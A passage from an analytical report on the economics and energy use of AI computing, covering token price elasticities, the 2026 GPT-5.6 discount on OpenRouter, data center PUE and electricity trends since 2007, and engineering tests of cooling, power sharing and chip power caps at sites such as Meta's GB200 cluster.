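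Zhang and colleagues estimated the same kind of elasticity in several ways. Across 261 versions of models, they found about 0.7, which is too low if expensive models have advantages that benchmarks miss. Tracking a model's sales after its developer changed the list price gave 0.87, with a range of 0.36 to 1.49. They also worked backward from profit margins, reasoning that a company facing an elasticity below 1 could earn more by raising its price. This gave 1.4 if a developer prices each model separately and 1.9 if it prices all its models together. All these figures include customers won from competing models, so they too overstate how much total use would grow.

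The cloud computing studies collected in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* come closer to measuring demand for computing itself. Their highest estimate, 1.2, is for Amazon's cloud service in 2013, when the business was young, and nearly all the more recent ones are below 1.

### The GPT-5.6 discount

A large discount in the summer of 2026 provided a more direct test. On July 9, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna. From July 27 to August 14, OpenRouter's customers could buy Terra and Luna at half price, while Sol, the most capable of the three, stayed at its list price. On July 30, OpenAI also cut its own list prices by 20% for Terra and 80% for Luna. For most of the discount period, OpenRouter's customers therefore paid 60% less for Terra and 90% less for Luna than at launch.

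OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* compares daily use during the discount with the 19 days before it. Terra's volume rose 5.6-fold and Luna's 13.8-fold, while Sol's rose by 11%. Given the price cuts, these increases imply elasticities of about 1.9 for Terra and 1.1 for Luna. The comparison probably overstates the discount's effect, because all three models were new in the earlier period and use was likely growing as customers tried them out. Sol's small rise suggests that this early growth was modest, though use of cheaper models may have grown at a different pace.

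Terra and Luna's combined share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 0.7% to 7.8%. Competing companies' models lost 5.3 percentage points and OpenAI's other models lost 1.9, so about three quarters of the gain came from rivals' share. But a model can lose share without being used less, and most rivals processed slightly more tokens than before. Even if none of Terra and Luna's tokens had replaced work on another model, the two would have added only about 8% to OpenRouter's volume. That is a small effect for price cuts of 60% and 90%, though it comes from only two of the hundreds of models on sale.

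More than 100,000 customers used Terra or Luna during the discount. In the six days after it ended, 32% of them used one of the models again, and 18% used them at least as much as before. Average daily volume was 38% higher than during the discount, which OpenRouter attributed mostly to a few very large customers. Six days is a short time to judge loyalty. The discount had also only partly ended, since OpenAI's list-price cuts remained and Luna still cost 80% less than at launch, so customers may have stayed because of the lower price.

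### Slow responses and new uses

Studies of daily prices and a 19-day discount measure only how customers respond in the short run. Before switching models, a company has to test the new one on its own work and adapt its software. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 12% of customers reconsider their choice each week, so half of the eventual response to a price change takes five and a half weeks. Building a new product that cheaper AI has made worthwhile takes much longer. Demirer and colleagues therefore do not rule out a strong response in demand over several years, even though daily price changes have little effect.

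AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to carry out a task, are the most obvious new use. Programming makes up about half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies by purpose, and by 2026 agents dominated the largest applications on the platform. A company might give an agent thousands of tasks that nobody would have typed into a chatbot, but a lower price only helps if the agent is good enough to finish them.

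Capability appears to matter more than price when customers choose a model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving a model's price raises its share of use relative to the alternatives about 1.6-fold. Raising its capability by one standard deviation, about as much as the best models improve in a year, raises that relative share about 15-fold. These estimates cover only market share, and nobody has measured the corresponding effects on total use.

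New model releases offer a rough check on total use, and here low prices look more important. Demirer and colleagues found that most major releases in 2025 did not visibly change OpenRouter's overall growth. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the most capable models at its release, mainly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to add use without displacing other models. Total volume also jumped after xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. Both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok Code Fast 1 were fast and cheap but not the most capable models of their time. Other events may have coincided with the releases, so these cases are only suggestive. They fit the view that greater capability makes a new use possible and a lower price then makes it common.

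The response may also weaken as a market matures. *Chart of the Day* (Kedrosky, November 2026) reported OpenRouter data showing that spending on tokens had stopped growing and that the elasticity was approaching zero. When prices fall and spending stays level, token use must be growing as fast as prices are falling. With an elasticity near zero, lower prices could not have caused that growth, so something else must have. However, Ramp's customers increased their AI spending 4.7-fold over the period that Tunguz describes, so the slowdown may be specific to OpenRouter.

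### From token prices to electricity and training

The studies measure responses to the price of tokens, and better cooling lowers that price by a smaller percentage than it lowers the cost of computing. The saving at the example site was 1.2% of cost. Zhang and colleagues put the median gross margin at 73%, so the cost of serving customers is about 27 cents of each dollar they pay. If a company passed on its savings dollar for dollar, its tokens would become about 0.3% cheaper. The price of a given level of AI capability falls by that much in about a day.

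Even for chips and algorithms, a price elasticity translates into a rebound only if prices fall because computing has become more efficient. If a company instead accepts a thinner margin, each token uses as much electricity as before, and any extra use adds to consumption. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in token prices to software and model design and almost none to chips. But software's share is whatever the other factors don't explain, so it probably includes thinner margins too. Du found that prices began falling faster in May 2024, when competition intensified.

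The two causes are hard to separate in the GPT-5.6 price cuts. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that improvements to its software had reduced the cost of serving the model by 20% and that its experiments had made token generation over 15% more efficient. Even if these gains were separate, together they would lower costs by only about 30%, far less than the 80% cut in Luna's price. The rest of the cut must have come from other savings, a lower margin, or both.

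Token counts are also an unreliable measure of computing. Du cites a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, which reduces the computing per token about 18-fold. A company that adopted such a design could serve 18 times as many tokens on the same chips, so Google's computing may have risen much less than its tokens, which rose 330-fold.

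The connection to frontier training is even weaker, because none of the studies measure how much computing developers use to train models. Customers' use affects training partly through revenue. If the elasticity for all of a developer's products together is above 1, revenue rises when tokens get cheaper, and the extra money can pay for larger training runs. If it is below 1, revenue falls, and the developer has to find the money elsewhere.

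Serving customers also takes up chips that developers could use to train new models. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reported that token prices fell sharply in the months before October 2026. A month later, *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* reported that rental prices for AI chips had risen over the year. This would be expected if AI use were growing faster than the supply of working chips. Cheaper tokens could then slow frontier training for a while, even if the revenue later pays for more chips. Rents would rise in the same way whether the shortage was of chips or of data centers with enough electricity to run them, so these prices don't show which is in short supply.

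## The historical record: PUE, electricity use and computing since 2007

Price studies follow customers for weeks or months, too short a time to see companies build new products and data centers around cheaper computing. Annual averages of PUE go back to 2007, and estimates of American data centers' electricity use go back to 2000. Both sides of the argument about backfire cite these longer records.

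### Average PUE since 2007

The Green Grid, an industry association, introduced PUE in 2007. The Uptime Institute, which certifies and advises data centers, has collected operators' annual averages since that year. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, report the following series:

| Year | Average PUE | Share of electricity reaching IT equipment |
|---|---|---|
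| 2007 | 2.50 | 40% |
| 2011 | 1.98 | 51% |
| 2014 | 1.65 | 61% |
| 2018 | 1.58 | 63% |
| 2019 | 1.67 | 60% |
| 2020 | 1.59 | 63% |
| 2021 | 1.57 | 64% |
| 2022 | 1.55 | 65% |
| 2023 | 1.58 | 63% |
| 2024 | 1.56 | 64% |
| 2025 | 1.54 | 65% |
| 2026 | 1.52 | 66% |

Operators made most of the progress before 2014, as they first learned how much electricity they were wasting and found cheap ways to save it. They ran server rooms warmer, kept hot exhaust air apart from cold supply air and improved their cooling controls. The fall in PUE from 2.50 to 1.65 let them supply 52% more power to IT equipment from the same total. The fall from 1.65 to 1.52 over the next twelve years added only 9%.

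Donnellan and colleagues explain that further upgrades to an old building are expensive and can interrupt service, so average PUE now improves mainly when new buildings open. Operators keep old buildings running because demand for capacity is strong and new equipment is costly. More than a quarter of respondents work in a data center over 15 years old.

The survey average weights a small server hall and a giant campus equally. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) weights sites by capacity instead, which lowers the 2026 average to 1.36. The weighted average has improved faster than the unweighted one since at least 2024.

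The largest operators do better still, with a PUE of around 1.1 according to Wiesner and colleagues. In *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, Koomey compares the figures that the top twenty operators publish and suggests that a company that controls its buildings, servers and software can design them to work together, while a landlord has to cool whatever its tenants install. Meta had the best combined result for electricity and water, followed by Amazon, whose cloud division funded the research. Frontier developers mostly use sites of this kind, so the slow decline of the survey average is a poor guide to their efficiency.

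### How PUE misleads

The survey covers only operators who choose to respond, 644 of them in 2026. The average PUE rose from 1.58 in 2018 to 1.67 in 2019, then fell to 1.59 in 2020. Thousands of data centers do not lose and regain efficiency that quickly, so the rise probably came from a change in who responded. It was larger than the total improvement from 2018 to 2026, although three consecutive small declines since 2023 suggest that the recent progress is real.

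The choice of site matters as much. Uptime Institute's *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (2025) describes the question as being about each operator's largest data center. In the 2026 survey, respondents' own data centers have an average PUE of 1.52, while their largest ones average 1.45. That difference of 0.07 is larger than the improvement over eight years.

PUE is flawed because it counts server fans as computing equipment. A site with 100 MW of IT power, including server fans, and 30 MW of overhead has a PUE of 1.30. If the operator lets the air get warmer, the site might save 4 MW of cooling, but the server fans would spin faster and use 5 MW more. The site would then draw 131 MW for the same computing, yet its PUE would improve to 1.25. The formula for a power-limited site would predict 4% more computing from that improvement, when the site could do slightly less.

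Removing fans has the opposite effect. If the same operator had switched to liquid cooling and eliminated 8 MW of fan power, the site would draw 6% less electricity, but its PUE would worsen to 1.33. Donnellan and colleagues warn that PUE also does not account for water, which many operators evaporate to save electricity on cooling. They consider PUE best suited to tracking one site over time or identifying a general trend in a large sample.

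PUE can also improve while total consumption rises. American data centers used about 76 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2018, according to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024). Smith and colleagues put the 2024 figure at 192 TWh and estimate that the average PUE fell from 1.55 to 1.45 over those years. Cooling and power losses shrank from 36% of the total to 31%, but grew from about 27 TWh to 60 TWh. PUE improved mainly because servers shifted to more efficient types of data center.

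Companies often report PUE alongside total electricity use. *Plateau That Never Comes* (2026) examines sustainability reporting by Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Equinix and finds that all five acknowledge rising demand while emphasizing efficiency and cleaner electricity. Google, for instance, reports that AI is driving up its data centers' electricity use and also stresses its low average PUE. *Plateau That Never Comes* objects that none of this binds the companies to limit their growth. The objection is fair, because a low PUE is compatible with any amount of growth.

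### The flat decade

In 2020 Eric Masanet and colleagues published an estimate of global data center electricity use in *Science*. Some earlier researchers had scaled up an old total in line with internet traffic or investment, which suggested that consumption might have doubled since 2010. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, explain that this method captures growing demand but largely misses improving efficiency. Masanet and colleagues instead estimated how many servers, storage drives and network devices were in use, how much power each drew, and how much their cooling added.

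Global data center electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh, according to *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020), which summarizes a paper Koomey co-wrote. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual machines, or simulated computers that share a physical server) rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level. Storage capacity grew 26-fold and data center traffic 11-fold, but the number of physical servers rose by only 30%.

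Electricity use per instance therefore fell by about 84% in eight years, or 20% a year. Better facilities account for a modest part of that, since PUE fell by 25%. More of the decline came from the servers and how operators used them. The energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four, and virtualization, the software that creates virtual machines, helped operators run five times as many instances per server. These two gains overlap, so they cannot simply be multiplied together.

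The precise figures make the plateau look more certain than it is. Instances vary in size, so 6.5 times as many may mean more or less than 6.5 times as much computing. The level of consumption is also disputed. *How much energy do data centers use?* contrasts an estimate of 196 TWh for 2020 from Masanet's group with one of 400 TWh from a group represented by Hintemann. Its author had helped review 258 published estimates and found only these two groups' global models credible. Consumption could still have plateaued at the higher level, but a twofold disagreement is large next to a change of 6%.

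### From office server rooms to cloud sites

Masanet and Lei give three reasons for the plateau: more efficient devices, virtualization, and the migration of computing to large cloud data centers. Shehabi and colleagues report that companies' internal data centers used over 60% of US server electricity in 2014 and about 10% in 2023. By then almost 80% went to the largest cloud companies' sites and to colocation facilities, where many customers rent space.

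Moving computing from office server rooms to the cloud saved electricity in two ways. Office server rooms typically had inefficient cooling and power equipment, and their servers were nearly idle most of the time because each company bought enough machines for its busiest hour. A cloud provider can build more efficient facilities and share each server among customers who are busy at different times.

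A company can make this move only once, and Mytton notes that the major AI labs never had office server rooms to leave. Virtualization also does little for training, since a large training run fills thousands of chips and leaves no spare capacity to share. Inference servers are more like the old office machines because they are often idle outside the busiest hours. Developers could save electricity by running more requests on each server, as long as they keep enough capacity for peak demand.

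Donnellan and colleagues found that ordinary companies still run 44% of their IT in data centers they own, although that figure is a share of workloads rather than of power. Internal sites have fallen to about a tenth of American server electricity use, so the savings left from moving the rest elsewhere are small compared with the growth in AI's electricity use.

### Growth after the plateau

American data centers used about 60 TWh a year from 2014 to 2016. Shehabi and colleagues estimate that consumption then rose to 76 TWh in 2018 and 176 TWh in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. Smith and colleagues put 2024 at 192 TWh, 14% above the 2023 figure in the same series, which implies that they now put 2023 at about 168 TWh. They lowered the 2023 estimate mainly because newer data showed fewer AI chips shipped and because they changed their assumptions about inference servers. *The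 Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions* (2026) puts worldwide data center use in 2024 at about 415 TWh, twice the *Science* paper's total for 2018, though the two estimates come from different models.

AI explains much, but not all, of the increase in US data center electricity use. Servers with AI chips used under 2 TWh in 2017 and more than 40 TWh in 2023. Use by conventional servers also roughly doubled, from about 30 TWh in 2014 to nearly 60 TWh. The plateau might therefore have ended without AI, though later and with slower growth.

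Researchers anticipated part of this. The *Science* paper estimated that the remaining efficiency gains could offset the electricity needed for the next doubling of computing, which at the pace of the 2010s would have taken about three years. Masanet and Lei warned in 2020 that AI in particular might outpace efficiency gains in the coming decade. Berkeley Lab, where Shehabi and Smith work, had been less cautious in 2016. Its main scenario showed flat electricity use until 2020, but actual use from 2018 onward exceeded every scenario it had published.

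All of these totals are modeled, including those for past years. The 2016 report put consumption in 2014 at 70 TWh, about 10 TWh more than the lab's current figure. The revision came partly from lower estimates of how much power the largest servers drew and partly from a new PUE model that assumes facilities run as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues admit is rarely true. Mytton finds that historical estimates now broadly agree, with three leading sources putting American consumption in 2024 between 177 and 192 TWh. But one of them, the International Energy Agency, extended Berkeley Lab's method, so they agree partly because they share assumptions.

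### Did efficiency cause backfire?

In *Data centers are more energy efficient than ever*, Urs Hölzle, who ran Google's technical infrastructure, welcomed the *Science* paper as validating the industry's efforts to save electricity. For people who doubt the Jevons paradox, the 2010s are the obvious example of efficiency keeping electricity use down. Critics, including Luccioni and colleagues, emphasize the later years, when chips and buildings kept improving and electricity use rose anyway.

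If efficiency had stayed at its starting level, electricity use would have grown at the same rate as computing. Backfire therefore occurred only if, without the efficiency gains, computing would have grown by less than electricity use actually did.

For 2010 to 2018, that would mean computing growing by less than 6% in eight years, which is hard to believe when internet use was spreading and people were taking up smartphones and streaming video. The plateau is therefore good evidence against backfire in that decade.

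The historical record is poor evidence about the size of the rebound, because it doesn't show how much computing would have grown without the efficiency gains. If computing would have grown 6.5-fold even at frozen efficiency, the rebound was zero. If it would only have doubled, the rebound was about 44%. In that case, efficiency gains would have cut electricity use by almost half, from 388 TWh to 205 TWh, while more than tripling the amount of computing. That outcome would be welcome to someone worried about the grid, but not to someone hoping that efficiency would restrain computing.

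Backfire is more plausible in the American figures since 2018. Electricity use grew 2.5-fold in six years, so backfire requires only that computing at frozen efficiency would have grown by less than 17% a year. Growth that slow is possible, because companies might have bought far fewer AI chips if each still did as little per dollar and per watt as in 2018, and some AI products might never have become affordable. But companies were also racing to build AI after ChatGPT's release, and many might have paid much more for the same computing. The data are not enough to determine which would have happened.

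Electricity reaching computing equipment grew by about 170%, and more efficient facilities cannot explain the rise. The fall in average PUE from 1.55 to 1.45 allowed only 7% more IT power for the same total electricity.

Electricity use may instead have risen after 2017 because efficiency stopped improving fast enough to offset growing demand once most office computing had moved to the cloud. If so, further efficiency gains would help curb electricity use, whereas under the backfire explanation they would increase it. Annual totals cannot show which explanation is right because demand, chips and investment all changed at the same time.

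Demand for AI may also drive efficiency, because it gives Nvidia and its rivals a reason to develop better chips. It can reduce efficiency too, as when operators keep old buildings open because they need the capacity. To isolate the effect of efficiency on demand, a researcher would need an improvement that reached some operators and not others for reasons unrelated to demand. National and global totals don't allow that comparison. Researchers also account for cooling and power losses in these totals by multiplying the electricity used by computing equipment by a modeled PUE. A lower PUE therefore automatically reduces the estimated total, and any rebound would appear only as extra equipment purchases.

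### Meta's data centers

Evidence from a single company avoids some of these problems. *Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta spent two years making its AI systems more energy-efficient by designing leaner models, keeping servers busier and adopting specialized chips. Together, these changes made the power required for AI work 28.5% lower than it would have been without them. Meta's total electricity demand for AI still rose. Wu and colleagues called this an example of the Jevons paradox, arguing that efficiency stimulates new uses of AI.

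They did not test that explanation or estimate how much electricity Meta would have used without the improvements. Their other data suggest that Meta had strong reasons to expand regardless. Between 2019 and 2021 the training data for two of its recommendation systems roughly doubled, and its recommendation models grew 20-fold in size because larger models gave better results. Its capacity for training AI grew 2.9-fold in a year and a half. Cheaper computing must have made this expansion easier to justify, but Meta might have expanded even at a higher cost, since recommendations are central to its business.

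### Training runs

*The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* looks more directly at frontier scaling, covering the 234 AI models with enough published information out of 897 in Epoch AI's database. The researchers calculated chip-hours for 131 of them by multiplying the reported number of chips by the length of the training run. For the other 103, they divided the total number of calculations by about 27% of the chip's top speed, which they assumed chips reach in practice. They then estimated electricity use from each chip's rated power and added an allowance for the data center. They estimated that training GPT-4 took about 57 million chip-hours and 33 gigawatt-hours.

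Electricity use per training run grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025, even though chips became exponentially more efficient. Models trained on more efficient chips tended to use more electricity in total. One suggested explanation is a "producer rebound", in which developers use efficiency gains to build larger models.

That correlation is weaker evidence of rebound than it looks. More efficient chips tend to be newer, and newer models are larger for many reasons, including bigger budgets and evidence that scale improves performance. Anything that rose steadily over the period would show the same relationship. The paper describes the pattern only as consistent with rebound, although one of its headings calls the effect "prevalent".

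Its measure of software efficiency has a separate problem. The paper assumes that better software lowers the computing used in training per model parameter, and it finds this ratio stable or rising. For a standard language model, however, the ratio mostly reflects how much text the developer trained it on. A developer who gets a better model by training a smaller one on more text would appear to have become less efficient. Epoch AI's estimate of threefold annual gains avoids this problem because it holds performance fixed.

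The sample may also understate the growth because it omits the experiments that precede a final training run, which can account for at least half of a model's total footprint. Still, with better chips, developers plainly trained much larger models instead of training the same models with less electricity. The data cannot show how large those models would have been if chips had not improved.

### Computers' share of GDP

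Spending on computers rose as a share of American GDP until 2000 and then fell. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* gives this as the counterexample to ever-rising spending. Computers became cheaper and more efficient both before and after 2000, so falling prices alone cannot explain the reversal, and an elasticity estimated from the 1990s would have been a bad guide to the following decade. The growth in AI spending since 2022 may likewise not last.

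Computers' share of GDP is also a loose guide to data centers. It includes personal computers, which use no data center electricity, and it can fall even as spending on computers rises, if the economy grows faster. According to Shehabi and colleagues, American data centers' electricity use roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, while computers' share of GDP declined.

The recent rise in AI investment is easier to connect to electricity use because the money goes to data centers and the equipment inside them. Epoch AI measures this investment by adding data center construction and networking equipment to U.S. spending on computers above its earlier trend. Treating the excess as AI investment is a reasonable way to measure the boom, but the earlier trend shows only what spending might have been without AI. Measuring the effect of efficiency would require an estimate of spending with AI but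 without better chips.

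## Engineering tests: how much more computing fits in the same power supply

Unlike annual totals, tests at a single site can isolate the effect of efficiency. Engineers keep the power supply fixed, change one thing and measure how much more computing the site does. They have run such tests on cooling, how power is divided among racks and chips, job scheduling, and cutting power when the grid is strained.

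Some of these methods reduce the electricity needed per calculation. Others let a site use more of the electricity it is already entitled to draw, which raises both computing and electricity use. Vendors tend to describe both kinds of methods as efficiency.

### Cooling with warm water

In an air-cooled data center, chillers (large refrigeration units) cool water, the water cools air, and fans blow the air through the racks. Air carries little heat, so cooling a rack full of AI chips takes a lot of cold air. In direct liquid cooling, pumps push coolant through metal plates fixed to the chips. A liquid carries thousands of times more heat than the same volume of air, so the pumps use less power than the fans they replace.

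The coolant can also be warmer, which reduces the need for chilling. If coolant has to enter the racks at 20°C, outdoor air at 30°C is too warm to cool it, so a chiller is needed. Nvidia designed its Vera Rubin racks, the generation after Blackwell, to accept coolant at 45°C. Air at 30°C can cool water to that temperature in a dry cooler, essentially a radiator with fans, so the chillers stay off.

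Nvidia's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt* gives a PUE of around 1.25 for Blackwell systems, which still cool about 20% of their capacity with air, and 1.1 for Vera Rubin, which is cooled entirely by liquid. At a power-limited 100 MW site, the lower PUE would raise IT power from 80 MW to 91 MW, a gain of 14%. The record site's power grows by that much in about 1.8 months. If the operator had no more chips to install, the site's draw would instead fall from 100 MW to 88 MW.

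These are a vendor's design values, and Nvidia does not specify whether they are peaks or annual averages. The difference matters because warm coolant saves the most power in mild weather. In its description of MaxLPS, a 2026 set of power-management tools, Nvidia acknowledges that chillers remain important in hot conditions and presents the benefit as a lower average PUE over the year. To use the saved power for computing, an operator has to install more chips than the site can run at full speed on the hottest afternoon, and slow them down when the chillers start. The electrical equipment also has to be large enough to supply the racks with the power that cooling doesn't use during the rest of the year.

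Nvidia adds that many operators run their cooling systems colder than necessary as a safety margin, because the controls react only after a sensor registers a temperature change and large AI clusters heat up and cool down quickly. Software that predicts heat from the chips' power draw could let operators run the coolant warmer.

A well-run site has less to gain. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW Meta data center with about 83,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB200 chips. The chips are liquid-cooled but the building was designed for air cooling, so racks beside the servers transfer heat from the coolant to the room's air, adding about 3% to the servers' power. For each main switchboard, Meta planned 2.7 MW for IT equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other mechanical systems. That implies a ratio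 of total power to IT power of about 1.11 at the switchboard, close to Nvidia's figure for Vera Rubin, though it leaves out electrical losses further upstream and counts the cooling racks as IT equipment. In the summer of 2025, cooling briefly used more power than Meta had planned for.

Nvidia also says its Blackwell systems are up to 25 times as energy-efficient as traditional air-cooled designs. Nearly all of a 25-fold gain must come from the chips and their software, because even a site with a PUE of 1.5 would get only 50% more computing from the same power if it eliminated cooling and all other overhead.

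### Sharing power between racks

Electricity reaches the racks through a tree of switchboards and panels, each with a circuit breaker. If the equipment below a breaker draws too much power for too long, the breaker trips and that equipment loses power. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes the usual precaution, which is to install so few servers that no breaker can trip. This leaves space, cooling and network capacity unused.

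Breakers can tolerate brief overloads. At Meta's site, a panel that feeds a few racks may tolerate a 10% overload for 17 minutes but trip within a minute at 40%. A main switchboard may trip within a minute at an overload of only 15%. An operator therefore has time to correct a small overload if software detects it within seconds.

Nvidia illustrates the waste with a budget for a site that draws 100 MW from the grid. Cooling and other facility overhead take 20 MW, and losses in the racks take 10 MW. Another 10 MW goes to operational inefficiency, meaning the time that chips lose to failures, restarts and saving their progress. That leaves 60 MW for AI work. Epoch AI's figure for a site of the same size is lower, at about 41 MW, mainly because it counts only the power that reaches the AI chips. Racks also rarely use all the power that operators reserve for them, a loss that Nvidia's budget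 does not show.

MaxLPS is designed to use this reserve. The operator assigns a power budget to each group of racks. The software measures the power draw of every chip, rack and group, finds racks that are using less than their allocation, and raises the limits of others that could use the difference. It then checks the group's total against the budget and repeats the process. In Nvidia's illustration, fixed allocations leave 170 kW of a 540 kW budget unused, and sharing makes room for another rack.

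Nvidia tested MaxLPS on inference with two open models, Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The power an operator has to reserve for each rack of GB200 chips fell from 125 kW to 90 kW with no loss of throughput. For Vera Rubin racks, it fell from 136 kW to 101 kW. The same power supply could therefore support 39% more GB200 racks or 35% more Vera Rubin racks.

These gains are relative to an operator who reserves every rack's maximum draw, which Meta had already stopped doing. Meta reserves 49 kW for a rack that would draw about 72 kW if every component ran at its maximum, partly because the components hardly ever peak together. Two such racks hold 72 GB200 chips, as many as one Nvidia rack, and together reserve about 98 kW. Compared with that, a 90 kW Nvidia rack would allow roughly 9% more racks, rather than 39%. The comparison is rough because Meta's racks carry extra processors and network cards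 and Meta sized them for training.

Nvidia notes that racks at a site that mostly trains models may draw more power than MaxLPS assumes, which leaves less power to share, so fewer racks fit at first. Frontier developers train at their largest sites, so the 35% and 39% figures are best read as upper limits for sites devoted to inference.

Sharing unused power among racks raises a site's electricity use. Suppose a row of racks has a 1,000 kW limit, and each rack reserves 125 kW but draws 90 kW on average. Eight racks fit, and they use 720 kW. If the operator shares the unused power, 11 racks fit and use 990 kW. Computing and electricity use both rise by 38% because each rack works exactly as before, so there is no energy saving for a rebound to offset. MaxLPS also includes settings that get more work out of each watt, and Nvidia reports that performance per watt rose about 1.5 times on GB200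 and 1.3 to 1.4 times on Vera Rubin. But Nvidia does not separate the effect of those settings from the effect of sharing, so its results do not show how much more electricity a fuller site would use.

### How much slack researchers have found

Oversubscription, the practice of installing more servers than the power supply could support at peak draw, predates AI. If a row of servers consistently draws less than its limit, designers can use the spare power to add more rows, as long as they can slow some servers down when too many draw heavily at once.

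According to *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026), a system in Google's data centers slows background jobs when power runs short and protects the jobs users are waiting for, which allowed 9% to 25% more oversubscription. On Microsoft's Azure, software learned which customers' virtual machines could tolerate being slowed, and the safe level of oversubscription doubled from about 6% to about 12%. These results come from ordinary cloud servers in commercial use and are well below Nvidia's figures.

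AI servers leave much less spare power during training than during inference. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of language models in cloud data centers, which found room for only about 3% oversubscription in training and about 21% in inference. *Lit Silicon* (2025) likewise describes training as using nearly all of the power provisioned for it. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results together, so their peaks coincide. Inference requests arrive at random, so servers tend to peak at different times. POLCA, a control system built by the researchers who ran the earlier study, raised the capacity of inference clusters by about 30% while rarely slowing the chips.

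The spare power capacity in inference can also shrink. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) simulated a hall of 240 servers answering requests in a pattern recorded on Azure. Each rack served an independent stream of requests, so the racks peaked at different times and the hall's power supply could support more of them than their rated power implied. If a news event or a popular product sent requests to every rack at once, fewer extra racks would fit.

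Running close to the limit can also damage equipment. The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026) reports that rapid power swings are breaking batteries, generators and cooling equipment or shortening their working lives. To keep the load steady, Meta uses software that gives the chips meaningless arithmetic when a training run pauses its calculations to exchange data. This deliberately wastes electricity and can draw almost 800 W per chip, but Ardestani and colleagues report that it affects the speed of the real work by less than 3%.

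### Running chips below full power

An operator can also set each chip's power cap below its maximum. The chip's speed then falls by a smaller percentage than its power use, so a site with a fixed power supply can do more work by running more chips at a lower speed.

Meta worked out the best cap before its GB200 chips arrived. Let *p* be the cap, *f*(*p*) a chip's speed at that cap, and *g*(*p*) the power that the site must set aside for each chip, including its share of processors, network equipment and fans. A site with a power budget *P* can hold *P* ÷ *g*(*p*) chips, so its total throughput is

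*P* × *f*(*p*) ÷ *g*(*p*).

Ardestani and colleagues estimated this for pre-training by simulation:

| Cap per chip | Speed of each chip | Throughput of the whole cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W (maximum) | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

Lowering the cap to 1,000 W reduces performance only slightly because some of the work runs at about the same speed. The chip's memory is equally fast at 1,000 W and at 1,200 W, and the time spent exchanging data with other chips hardly changes. Performance falls more at lower caps, and memory bandwidth is 15% lower at 800 W. The cluster also gains less computing than the chips' power savings alone would allow, because every added chip needs processors and network equipment that draw the same power whatever the cap.

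Meta chose 960 W, or 80% of the maximum. It projected that the site would then hold about 86,000 chips, instead of 74,000 at full power, and deliver about 11% more throughput. Other limits, such as the number of connections on the network switches, kept the actual number to about 83,000.

Two later adjustments brought smaller gains in throughput, about 2% each. After installation, Meta found that the sensors in the racks' power supplies were overstating the draw, so it corrected for the error and raised the cap to 1,020 W. It then introduced Dimmer, software that reads the power of each panel and switchboard every second. When the load on one reaches 97% of its limit, Dimmer lowers the caps of the chips connected to it. This safeguard let the chips run closer to the limit the rest of the time.

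Meta could not recover 5% to 10% of the site's power, because some switchboards happened to feed more equipment than others. Switchboards had about 160 kW to spare on average, or 100 W per chip, but 13% had less than 50 kW. Raising the cap only where power was available would have helped little, since a synchronized training run moves at the speed of its slowest chip. Moving racks to even out the load would have meant re-laying much of the site's optical fiber.

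Capping reduces the electricity needed per calculation, by about 10% in Meta's case. Meta used the whole saving to run more chips, so the site uses as much power as it would have with fewer chips at full speed. Ardestani and colleagues call electricity the most significant bottleneck in AI, ahead of the supply of chips, and treat the utility bill as secondary.

The best power cap, and therefore how efficiently the hardware runs, depends on which input is scarce. Meta's plan needed 16% more chips to get 11% more throughput, so each unit of computing cost more in hardware. A developer limited by money would rarely accept that, and one that could not get more chips would run the ones it had at 1,200 W.

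Inference allows deeper power caps. Operators often split the work of answering a request between two sets of chips, one that reads the prompt and one that writes the answer. The chips that write the answer spend most of their time waiting on memory, so they lose little speed when their power is cut. *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) tested a separate cap for each stage on a single server. Average power fell by 22.6%, enough to run about 29% more copies of the model on the same power budget. For one pair of stages, the method saved 7.39 kWh a day compared with no power control and 3.77 kWh compared with the chip vendor's own power setting, so the vendor's setting captured about half of the saving.

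Power can also move between the chips in one server. In *Power Aware Dynamic Reallocation For Inference* (2026), researchers limited a server's eight AMD chips to a combined 4,800 W, below their total rating of 6,000 W, and divided that power unevenly according to which stage each chip was working on.

All these gains are small compared with the gain from a new generation of chips. By Meta's planning figures, the 150 MW site would do 1.9 times as much work with GB200 chips as with the older H100s, even though it would hold fewer chips.

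### Keeping chips busy

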